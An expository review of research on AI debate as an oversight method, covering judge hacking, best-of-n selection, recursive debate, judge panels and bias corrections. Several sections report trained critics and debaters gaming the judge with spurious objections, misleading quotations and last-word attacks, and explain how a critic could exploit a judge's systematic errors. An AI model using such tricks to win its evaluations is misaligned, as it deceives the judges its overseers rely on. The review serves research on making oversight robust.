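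In one of these debates, the proposer correctly solved an equation, and the critic vaguely urged the judge to examine the proposer's use of calculus. The proposer defended the derivation in its rebuttal, and the judge accepted the answer.

The rebuttal did not make the debaters more honest. The critic's speech stayed much the same, and the proposer replied with bold type, capitals and accusations of its own. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematical details. Its verdicts got worse at about the same rate as the stronger judge's in the shorter debate, though from a lower starting point, so the extra speech slowed the hacking but did not stop it.

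Preliminary tests with the stronger judge found no benefit from a rebuttal. Rebuttals also barely affected verdicts in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, which involved no training, but *When does debate help a weak judge?* cautions that this result doesn't rule out a benefit during training.

### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics under a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with harsh, spurious objections, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. When the critic could speak twice, it learned to agree with the solution first, then attack it in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

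The proposer's accuracy can rise under such a judge because training depends on the difference in reward between solutions. If the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, correct solutions still earn three times as much reward on average, so the proposer has a reason to get the answer right. But the judge wrongly rejects 70% of correct solutions, so its verdict on any particular solution would be unreliable. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar result with their misleading critic, which made the weakened judge less reliable without preventing the proposer from improving.

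Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own main result largely to what each model could do before training. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model that Wells and colleagues trained, could already solve and judge most of the problems in their easier dataset. Kenton's team thinks this is why Wells's team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. The model that Kenton's team trained still had much to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions. Kenton's team also used more capable models and harder problems, and trained all of the model's parameters.

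The word limits could explain at least as much. When Kenton and colleagues let their own critic write without a word limit, it also came to dominate the judge. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which factor mattered most.

### An earlier success with hidden stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) ran the first training experiment to improve a debate judge's accuracy. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, to argue for assigned answers about the hidden stories from QuALITY. Each side spoke twice, and the judge saw which quotations came from the story.

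The researchers first trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Before this training, the judge agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. A consultant trained against that judge could easily have exploited its tendency to agree.

They then had the debater write two speeches for the same side and trained it to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in that side. The target strength of the preference was

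P(speech 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the judge's levels of confidence after each speech and γ is a scaling constant. If γ is 10 and the speeches leave the judge 70% and 50% confident, the target is 88%. The formula has no term for whether the speech is true, so honesty pays only if honest speeches persuade the judge better.

Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters were trained (p < 10⁻⁶). Training consultants to be more persuasive brought no such gain. But much of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy came from the judge seeing both cases together. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge side-by-side speeches from two consultants who did not answer each other, most of the difference in accuracy disappeared.

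These debaters had less opportunity to fabricate evidence than the critic in the mathematics experiment, because the judge could tell real quotations from invented ones. They could still claim that a real quotation proved more than it did. A trained debater argued that the family were missionaries by quoting a character's plans for a community where "We can have all the babies we want", although the quoted words don't refer to a mission.

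### Choosing the best of many speeches

Best-of-n selection offers a cheaper way to study this pressure. A model writes n answers, the judge scores them, and only the highest-scoring one survives. If a pool contains N answers ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best) by the judge, the chance of selecting the answer with rank k is

P(k) = (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws ranks above k, and the second is the chance that all of them rank below it. Suppose the judge's favourite among 50 answers is wrong but sounds authoritative. A single draw picks it 2% of the time, best-of-10 18% and best-of-20 33%.

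The research group Arcadia Alignment applied this method to both sides of a debate in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. Without reasoning first, the main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The 28 questions covered programming, grid puzzles and mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

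On programming, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. On the grid puzzles, the same method raised accuracy by about 20 points, so selecting for a weak judge's approval isn't always harmful. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming and proof questions. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and grid puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Giving the proposer more room to think could not explain the gains on programming and grid puzzles, but on proofs it worked better than debate.

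Selecting the most damaging critiques had no measurable benefit over using ordinary ones. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs in the mathematics experiment, where a frozen critic helped no more than no critic. The results may differ because best-of-n only selects from answers the model already tends to write, while reinforcement learning can develop new tricks that a frozen critic has never learned to expose. Arcadia Alignment also warns that its sample was too small to detect modest gains, and that best-of-n can't show whether a trick carries over from one question to another.

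The critics could not reason privately before writing, so they often listed several supposed flaws, realised that these were mistaken, and only then found a real one. The earlier mistakes gave the judge reason to doubt the critics, which made their valid criticisms less persuasive.

### Systematic errors in recursive debates

In a recursive debate, the debaters break a long argument into smaller claims until they reach one the judge can settle directly. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and they call urgently for solutions to judge hacking. They suggest diverse juries as one remedy.

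Systematic errors are more harmful here than random ones. Suppose an honest argument has 20 sound steps, and a dishonest critic may challenge any one of them. If the judge makes random errors on 10% of its readings, asking it five times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 0.9%. If the judge always misjudges certain kinds of step, repeating the question doesn't help, and the critic can challenge any such step in the argument.

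Now suppose that each step has an independent 10% chance of being one the judge always misjudges. The chance that the argument contains at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A critic that has learned to recognise these steps can challenge one of them and win. The honest side then wins only 12% of the time, although the judge is right about 90% of individual steps. The 12% figure is a worst case because it assumes that the critic knows the judge's weaknesses perfectly, but training against a fixed judge would move the critic closer to that point. A lying proposer could use the same knowledge to put its false claim in a step that the judge tends to accept.

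### What a safety case requires of the judge

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers what such an argument would need for a system trained through debate. Debate is only one of four ingredients in making the reward favour the behaviour that developers want. The others are good human input, guarantees that training has explored the possible strategies well enough, and a solution to obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are hidden too well for the opponent to find.

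The sketch also relies on training that continues while the system is in use, and it covers only low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is disastrous. Occasional errors by the judge could therefore be acceptable, but systematic errors are harder to tolerate because the system would keep learning from them.

The need for good human input applies most directly to the judge, because human judgements have to set the standard for the reward, whether people judge the debates themselves or train a model to do it. If those judgements reward invented quotations, training will teach the debaters to invent more of them. Better exploration would make this worse, because debaters that try enough strategies are likely to find a rare weakness in the judge that an ordinary accuracy test might miss.

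## Panels of judges that vote or discuss

A debater trained against one judge can learn that judge's mistakes. Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggested diverse juries as a remedy, since a trick that fools one judge may not fool the rest. A panel can vote straight away or discuss the case first. Voting helps only if the judges make different mistakes, and discussion can make their mistakes more alike.

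### When a vote beats a single judge

Suppose three judges are each right about 70% of claims and make their errors independently. The majority is right when all three judges are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

A majority vote of seven independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would be right 87.4% of the time. But if the judges all make exactly the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Voting also lowers accuracy when the judges are usually wrong. Three independent judges who are each right 40% of the time reach only 35.2%.

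Most real panels fall between complete independence and complete agreement. Suppose the three judges give identical verdicts, right or wrong, on a share r of the claims and rule independently on the rest. The majority's accuracy is then

0.70 × r + 0.784 × (1 − r)

The panel's accuracy is 74.2% when r is 0.5 but 70.8% when r is 0.9, which is hardly better than one judge's. In this simple model, r is also the correlation between any two judges' errors, which researchers can measure.

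In the TechCorp case, three judges with the article might each overlook a different detail, so at least two would usually notice that the $150 million figure isn't in it. But three copies of a model that has memorized a real loss of $150 million from its training data would probably all accept the figure.

A panel is also harder to exploit when its judges have independent weaknesses. In the earlier example of an honest argument with 20 steps, a critic had an 88% chance of finding a step that a single judge always misjudges. If three judges each independently have a 10% chance of misjudging any given step, the majority has a 2.8% chance of misjudging it, and the critic's chance of finding such a step falls to about 43%. If all three judges misjudge the same steps, the critic's chance stays at 88%.

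### Early gains from discussion

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported that discussion made a panel agree more closely with people. Their system, *ChatEval*, first released in 2023, used copies of one model with different roles, such as a critic, a news author and a member of the public. In the main test, two copies compared chatbot answers to 80 open-ended questions, each speaking twice. The researchers counted a verdict as accurate if it matched the majority of three human annotators.

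| Model | One judge | Average of separate judgements | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 55.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4 | 60.8% | 61.5% | 63.8% |

The middle column shows how much the panel gained from averaging several judgements without discussion. Discussion did better than averaging with both models, although with GPT-4 the difference was about two questions out of 80.

Giving the judges different roles seems to have mattered. When every copy of GPT-3.5 had the same role, the panel was 53.8% accurate after discussion, no better than one judge. Adding roles tended to help, but adding turns of discussion did not.

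The results were less encouraging on groundedness, the closest to hallucination detection of the four qualities that the panel rated in a separate test on chatbot dialogue. GPT-4's groundedness ratings had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.774 when it judged alone, 0.781 when the researchers averaged separate judgements, and 0.722 after discussion. For GPT-3.5, discussion did better than a single judge (0.602 against 0.576), but averaging did better still (0.661).

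*When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reviews several later panels that also agreed with people more closely than a single judge did. In one of them, CourtEval, a grader proposes a score, a prosecutor attacks it, a defender answers, and the grader makes a final revision. The main tests of these systems measured agreement with human ratings of qualities such as coherence and engagement. A panel could score higher on these tests without getting better at noticing an invented figure.

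### Three judges discussing the same evidence

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested a panel on groundedness. Three GPT-5.5 Chat agents received a claim and the evidence for it. A sceptic looked for contradictions and gaps, an advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and a domain expert checked details such as names and quantities. All three were judges, so none had to defend an assigned answer.

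Each agent first gave a verdict, a confidence level and its reasons, without seeing the others' answers. In the second round, it read the first-round arguments and could change its verdict. A fixed program then combined the final votes. Two votes for "grounded" or two for "not grounded" decided the case, and the sceptic's veto applied only when no two votes matched. If the program abstained, Ji counted the result as wrong.

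The test used 1,950 examples from six datasets, each with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. VitaminC and WiCE contain claims checked against Wikipedia evidence, SciFact contains scientific claims, and RAGTruth and HaluEval contain model outputs with and without hallucinations. For the sixth dataset, Composed, Ji joined WiCE claims in groups of four and labelled a group as grounded only if the evidence supported all four.

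The table compares the panel with a single GPT-5 mini judge. The error rates follow from Ji's published accuracy and recall figures and include abstentions.

| Dataset | Single judge | Panel | Difference in points (95% interval) | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 (4.5 to 12.4) | 5% → 6% | 42% → 24% |
| Composed | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 (0.8 to 3.5) | 3% → 3% | 100% → 96% |
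| RAGTruth | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 (−0.2 to 4.2) | 56% → 45% | 16% → 23% |
| HaluEval | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 (−1.9 to 2.9) | 19% → 21% | 16% → 14% |
| WiCE | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 (−3.9 to 0.0) | 22% → 18% | 13% → 21% |
| SciFact | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 (−6.9 to −2.0) | 7% → 9% | 30% → 37% |

The panel did reliably better on two datasets and reliably worse on one. The gain on Composed has little practical value because both systems rejected almost every group of claims, including fully supported ones, and a judge that rejected everything would score 50%.

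These differences don't show the effect of discussion, because the single judge used a different model from the panel. A single GPT-5.5 Chat judge might have matched the panel on VitaminC or beaten it on SciFact. Ji calls this the study's largest limitation and says a proper test would compare one GPT-5.5 Chat judge with the panel on the same prompts and evidence.

On three of the datasets, Ji also compared the panel with a reasoning model as the single judge, and the panel scored lower on all three. With this change of judge, the panel went from 8.5 points ahead to 1.3 behind on VitaminC and from 2.0 ahead to 2.3 behind on RAGTruth. On WiCE it stayed about 2 points behind. These new differences don't match the panel scores in the main comparison. On VitaminC, for example, the reasoning model scored 90.9% and the panel had scored 85.3%, a difference of 5.6 points instead of 1.3. Ji may have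 used another run of the panel or a different set of examples, so only the direction of these results is informative.

### A different threshold or new evidence

Ji argues that discussion mostly changed how much support the panel required before accepting a claim (its decision threshold). A stricter panel accepts fewer hallucinations but rejects more sound claims, as happened on RAGTruth and WiCE. On VitaminC the panel was more lenient, which helped because the single judge had rejected 42% of the supported claims. SciFact fits this account less well because both error rates rose. The comparison is also between two different models, which may have had different thresholds before any discussion.

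Ji used numerical representations of meaning to measure how far each of the panel's second-round arguments was from the first-round arguments. The median distance was 0.068, where 0 means that an argument closely repeats earlier material, and only 5% of the arguments scored above 0.347. By this measure, most agents repeated points already made. The measure could miss a small but decisive correction, such as replacing $2.3 billion with $2.1 billion. Ji accepts that some second-round arguments may have been useful.

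The agents' confidence changed little between rounds and was a poor guide to accuracy. Second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence but at only 0.10 with accuracy. Verdicts with a stated confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, while those at 0.9 or above were right about 58% of the time. A panel that gave more weight to its most confident member would therefore gain little accuracy.

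The three roles also made many of the same errors. Ji measured this by calculating the correlation between two agents' errors in the same way as the Matthews coefficient. The table gives the results for the datasets where the sceptic's and advocate's errors overlapped most and least, and for all six datasets combined.

| Pair of agents | Composed | WiCE | All six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic and advocate | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
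| Sceptic and domain expert | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Advocate and domain expert | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

On WiCE, the sceptic's errors were fairly distinct, so its vote could have corrected the others. But the advocate and the domain expert almost always erred together, and the program let two matching votes win before it checked for the sceptic's veto. The pair therefore often acted as a single judge with enough votes to decide the verdict.

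Rewriting the roles did not remove the shared errors. Ji used an automatic method to revise the agents' instructions and tested seven revised versions on 120 new examples. The best raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%, and a second test found a gain of 5 points. However, the first gain was no longer significant after Ji corrected for the seven versions tested (p ≈ 0.11), and repeated runs of the original panel varied by about 3 points. The original panel had abstained on all seven examples that the best version corrected. Every version was wrong on the same 49 of the 120 examples, usually because it rejected a supported claim.

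On WiCE, the panel was right 83.6% of the time when the agents could see the full history of earlier rounds and 78.8% when Ji hid it, which suggests that the discussion did more than repeat first impressions. This comparison used the same model throughout, so it is better evidence about discussion than the comparison with GPT-5 mini. But it covers only one dataset, and the paper gives no confidence interval. The agents could also have improved by moving towards a better threshold, without finding new evidence.

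### The first speaker's influence

Ji ran every example with the three roles in all six possible speaking orders. The gap between the best and worst order was 1.6 points on RAGTruth and at most 4 points on every other dataset except SciFact, where accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2%. Order had a larger effect than hiding the agents' identities or changing the randomness of their answers.

The panel's verdicts tended to shift towards the first speaker's preference: it rejected more claims when the sceptic spoke first and accepted more when the advocate did. A designer could use this to offset a known error, for example by letting the advocate start if the panel rejects too many supported claims. The right order would depend on the data, so the designer would need labelled examples to choose it.

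The panel needed six model calls for each claim, so Ji tried using a small classifier to decide which cases needed discussion. In a trial with 50 examples from each of three datasets, this used 24% to 45% fewer tokens with no detectable loss of accuracy, though a loss could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

### Whether discussion amplifies bias

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discussion makes judges more sensitive to irrelevant features. A judge scored two chatbot answers, a critic challenged the verdict, and the judge kept or changed its scores. This continued for three rounds. The researchers encouraged the critic to disagree regardless of its own assessment of the first verdict.

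They then swapped the order of the answers, lengthened one of them, or added a statement that most people preferred one. None of these changes should matter, so they counted how often the final verdict stayed the same. The table gives the share of unchanged verdicts on MT-Bench when the same model played both judge and critic. Each cell lists the share for the judge alone, after one round, and after three.

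| Model | Order swapped | One answer lengthened | Claimed majority preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% → 72% → 72% | 75% → 69% → 70% | 75% → 72% → 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% → 67% → 65% | 72% → 64% → 60% | 75% → 67% → 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% → 77% → 73% | 72% → 67% → 66% | 78% → 76% → 76% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 77% → 70% → 70% | 74% → 65% → 66% | 73% → 69% → 69% |

Consistency dropped after the first round in every pairing of models, and later rounds did not restore it. Asking the judge to reason about the task before reading the answers had a similar effect. The large DeepSeek-V3 model lost as much consistency as some of the smaller ones.

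Ma and colleagues' measure supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that debate amplifies bias, because it counts every changed verdict, including changes away from the longer answer or the supposed majority. A critic that always objects could make the judge more erratic without making it more biased. Running each discussion twice with no changes would show how much of the drop was random, and counting only changes towards the favoured answer would show how much was bias.

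A meta-judge, which reads several judges' verdicts and gives its own, did not have the same problem. The judges worked separately, so none could influence another. The meta-judge's overall consistency was typically within 2% of a single judge's, and it became less sensitive to order as more judges were added. On a second dataset, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict after the order was swapped 79% of the time when it judged alone and 85% of the time when it first read the verdicts of four models.

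The choice of critic also made a difference. The researchers used a critic model modified so that the order of the answers could not affect it. After three rounds of answering this critic directly, GPT-4o-mini's consistency was 83%, compared with 65% when it argued with another copy of itself. But adding the modified model to a meta-judge's group of judges brought no clear benefit, because the meta-judge did not favor its verdicts.

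### Panels that have read a debate

In Carro and colleagues' experiments on science and technology, some judges gave individual verdicts after a debate and then reached a panel verdict by voting or discussion.

Voting produced the most accurate human panels. In a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With each vote weighted by the person's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both). Under weighted voting, one person who chooses the true statement with a confidence of 90 can outvote two who choose the false one with confidences of 40 and 45.

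Most of that gain came from reading the debate. Afterward, the people in these panels were individually right about 61% of the time, so weighted voting added roughly 4 points. The resulting 65% is close to the 66% that three independent judges with that accuracy would reach. Weighting by confidence could help because the more confident people were more often right, which was hardly true of Ji's agents.

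Discussion did not measurably improve people's accuracy. Groups of two to four talked for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their members' accuracy went from 63.0% after the debate to 62.2% after the discussion. When people instead discussed the debate individually with two language models, each arguing for one of the statements, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

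In the language-model panels, the researchers gave each judge a true or false general belief. Judges with the true belief had a majority of one in half the panels and were in the minority in the other half. If every judge had kept its belief and answered accordingly, a majority vote would have been right half the time. The table shows the results for panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges.

| Method | Before debate | After debate or discussion |
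|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% |

Neither gain was significant, nor was any other type of language-model panel's gain from reading the debate. Panels of seven judges did no better than panels of three, as one would expect when all the judges are copies of one model and most share the same belief.

Discussion did not make these panels more accurate. When the three judges could still disagree at the end, their average accuracy was about 50.5% before discussion and 50.0% after. When they had to reach a consensus, the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). The loss came from panels where most judges started with the true belief. Those panels' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, so the need to agree sometimes led a correct majority to give way.

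### Pressure from the majority

In the three-judge panels, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion more often than judges in the majority. The rates were 25.1% and 8.2% without a consensus rule, and 53.8% and 5.1% with one.

In panels of three Claude judges, outnumbered judges abandoned a true belief 25.8% of the time and a false belief 17.7% of the time, even though those with the true belief had been slightly more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the premise that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. It might also mean that the judges more firmly followed the instruction to hold a false belief, and the difference was not significant once the researchers accounted for confidence.

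Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found similar pressure in logic puzzles where agents had to work out which characters were lying. An agent that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, an agent that had sided with it corrected itself between 3.6% and 34.4% of the time, depending on the model, and stronger models were better at resisting the majority.

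Yet discussion helped greatly with these puzzles. On those with four characters, the share of fully correct team solutions rose from 17% to 69%. Part of the gain may come from the tie-breaking rule, which let a strong model settle cases without a majority, but the agents' individual accuracy also rose from 35% to 77%. An agent can check a proposed solution against the characters' statements without trusting whoever proposed it. A judge who reads a claim about an unfamiliar scientific discovery can't check it this way, and so may be influenced more by how many people or models are on each side.

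Mixed panels did better in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. In panels of seven judges drawn from five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, discussion raised average accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). In panels of seven Claude judges, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1% after discussion. Outnumbered judges in the mixed panels also adopted the right answer more often than they abandoned it (27.8% of the time versus 11.1%).

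The researchers also gave each member of the mixed panels a different demographic profile, so the benefit might have come from the profiles rather than from the mix of models. Some of the models were better than Claude at correcting a false belief after a debate, and they may have passed the right answer on to the others. Wu and colleagues similarly found that the strength of the individual models mattered most in their puzzles, and that mixing models gave a modest further gain when strong ones took part.

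Carro and colleagues call their panel results preliminary. They did not test voting in mixed panels, where different models read the same debate and vote without discussing it. This arrangement is the most likely to keep the judges' errors independent.

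## Corrections for judge bias and what remains after them

Corrections for judge bias can change the text the judge reads, its instructions, its training or the scores it gives. Researchers have tested most of them on pairs of finished answers, so their effect on debates is largely inferred.

### Judging in both orders

The usual correction for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. Soumik compared this method with others on samples from two benchmarks. The MT-Bench sample had 400 comparisons of ordinary chatbot answers, some of which people had called ties. The LLMBar sample had 200 pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, so a tie is always wrong.

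The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label. "Reasons first" means the judge had to analyse the answers step by step before deciding. "Combined" adds a list of five criteria to that prompt and runs it with the answers in both orders.

| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Both orders | Reasons first | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Both orders | Reasons first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
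| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

Judging in both orders doubled the number of judge calls. It raised agreement on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 points and lowered it on LLMBar by 1.5 to 11.1 points. The scoring makes a loss on LLMBar almost inevitable because a tie counts as wrong. If the judge is right in the first order but changes its verdict in the second, a correct verdict becomes a tie. If it is wrong in the first order, it can at best reach a tie.

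A debate between a right and a wrong answer resembles LLMBar in this respect. A judge that has to name a winner should therefore average its log-odds over the two orders instead of declaring a tie.

Agreement between the two orders doesn't make a verdict right. A judge that remembers a real $150 million loss at TechCorp may accept the invented figure whichever side speaks first. That judge has no position bias and still misses the hallucination. A more consistent judge can even be less accurate, as with these two imaginary judges, which each read 100 debates in both orders:

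| Judge | Right both times | Wrong both times | Split | Consistency | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 70% |
| B | 75 | 5 | 20 | 80% | 85% |

Reversing the order exposes judge B's 20 unstable verdicts but gives no sign of judge A's 30 mistakes.

### Equal length and plain text

A word limit is the simplest way to equalise length, and it also helped keep critics from dominating the judge during debate training. It stops a debater from winning by writing more, but the debater can still fill the space with padding or invented details.

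Length control, a statistical alternative, models how the judge's preference depends on the difference in length between two answers, then estimates what the judge would have preferred if they had been equally long. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) compared length control and three other existing corrections on five sets of human preferences. None of the four reduced the judge's length-related error by more than about 22% (median across datasets). Length control also treats padding and substance alike, so it could penalise a speech that is longer because it quotes more evidence.

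Soumik recommends either using a program to strip headings, bold type and bullet points before judging or telling the judge to ignore formatting, but tested neither. Making the judge reason first reduced its preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the tested strategies reduced length bias in every judge.

A judge can become more accurate without losing a bias. The combined method raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, the largest gain for any judge, but Claude's formatting bias also rose slightly, to 0.73. The improved prompt evidently helped Claude judge ordinary answers but didn't make it less susceptible to markdown.

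### Warnings and self-criticism

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of prompting a judge to correct a bias. The first warns the judge about the specific bias before the judge reads the answers. In the second, the judge gives a verdict, considers whether the bias influenced it, and decides again.

The tests covered seven biases, with 500 examples each. For authority bias, a language model added references to made-up studies and institutions to wrong answers from TruthfulQA and left the right answers plain. For confidence bias, it made the wrong answers assertive and the right ones hesitant.

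Each cell gives the percentage of correct verdicts with an ordinary prompt, with a warning and after self-criticism. The last row instead gives consistency between the two orders.

| Feature | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |
| Confident tone | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2 | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2 |
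| Formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |
| Length | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |
| Claimed majority preference | 95.4 / 96.8 / 97.4 | 88.4 / 89.0 / 92.8 | 90.2 / 95.8 / 96.2 |
| Positive tone | 86.4 / 90.8 / 89.8 | 86.2 / 86.0 / 89.4 | 78.9 / 81.2 / 82.5 |
| Order (consistency) | 87.4 / 85.6 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 83.9 / 78.2 | 83.7 / 86.4 / 87.8 |

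Self-criticism improved 20 of the 21 results but required extra model calls. The warning required none and improved 13 results, but it made seven slightly worse. Those seven included all three results for formatting, so telling a judge to ignore formatting may not help much.

Fabricated citations misled all three judges more than any other feature. The warning corrected more of these errors than self-criticism did, though only by two verdicts for gpt-oss. Claude initially got 106 of the 500 pairs wrong; the warning corrected 62 of these and self-criticism 28. When self-criticism failed, Claude typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but kept its wrong verdict, concluding that the verdict was unbiased because the answer was still relevant to the question. Even with the warning, the three judges chose the answer with the fabricated citations 9%, 17% and 25%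 of the time.

The test may also overstate how well the warning works. Only the wrong answers had citations, so a judge could score 100% by rejecting whichever answer cited a source. In a debate, that rule would also penalize the honest side for citing sources. A fairer test would include right answers with genuine citations. Yin and colleagues also don't report accuracy on the same questions without the citations, so some of the original errors may have come from ignorance rather than bias.

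Both methods involved telling the judge which bias to look for, but a user may not know this. When the self-criticism prompt asked Claude only about "any systematic bias", its accuracy with fabricated citations was 80.8%, two points higher than with the ordinary prompt. Describing all seven biases in the prompt raised accuracy to 84.4%, the same as when the prompt named the right one, so a list of likely biases seems more useful than a general request for fairness.

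The researchers also tried an outside critic, RBD-8B, a small model trained to detect four of the biases. It reduced accuracy in five of the nine tests on the other three biases. On order bias, which it was trained to detect, it cut Gemma's consistency from 83.7% to 60.4%.

### Training the judge

Zhou and colleagues trained judges to resist the twelve biases in JudgeBiasBench. For most of the biases, GPT-4o wrote additional wrong answers with a feature such as a confident tone or a cited authority. Judges that write out a verdict were first trained on examples of GPT-4o's reasoning, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. Reward models, which return only a score, learned to score the right answer above all the wrong ones.

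The table compares this training with ordinary training without biased examples. The bias rate is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong when the feature appears. JudgeBench is a separate set of difficult pairs, each with an unambiguous right answer. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Training | Bias rate | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, biased pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
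| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | Ordinary | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | Bias-aware | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Ordinary | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Bias-aware | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Ordinary | 31.2 | 79.8 | 60.0 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Bias-aware | 9.3 | 77.2 | 83.7 | 56.6 |

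The bias rate fell by 50% to 70%. Accuracy fell by 1 to 2.6 points on the original pairs and by 2.6 to 4 points on JudgeBench. On three other general benchmarks, the reward models improved slightly and the judge with written verdicts got slightly worse. The loss on JudgeBench may be avoidable. The reward models' bias-aware training added biased examples and also changed the training objective. When the researchers added the examples but kept the old objective, the Qwen reward model's bias rate fell to 14.4% and its JudgeBench score rose to 63.1%.

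The trained judges were 5 to 6.5 points more accurate on the biased pairs than on the original ones. A judge that ignored a confident tone or a citation should do about equally well on both. The extra accuracy suggests that the judges learned to treat these features as signs of a wrong answer, probably because the features were always added to wrong answers in training. Such a judge might resist a debater who invents a source but also distrust an honest debater who cites a real one.

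Adding more biased examples did not help. When there were as many biased examples as ordinary ones, the judge that gives written verdicts had a bias rate of 11.9%, and its score on RMB, one of the general benchmarks, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%. The tests covered the same twelve biases as the training, so they don't show whether the judges would resist a new one.

### Recalibrating the judge's confidence

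Calibration leaves the judge unchanged and corrects the probabilities it reports. A judge is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it says 70%. It can meet this standard overall and still be overconfident in one kind of case, such as when the first answer is longer. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* defines the bias in a group of cases g as

bias(g) = max over I of | E[ Y − f(X) | g(X) = 1, f(X) ∈ I ] |

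Here X is a comparison and f(X) is the judge's stated probability that a person would prefer the first answer. Y is 1 if the person did prefer it and 0 otherwise. I is a band of confidence, such as 70% to 80%, and E is an average. Suppose the judge's probability averages 75% in this band when the first answer is longer, but people prefer that answer only 60% of the time. The error is 15 percentage points, and the correction lowers the judge's probability to about 60%.

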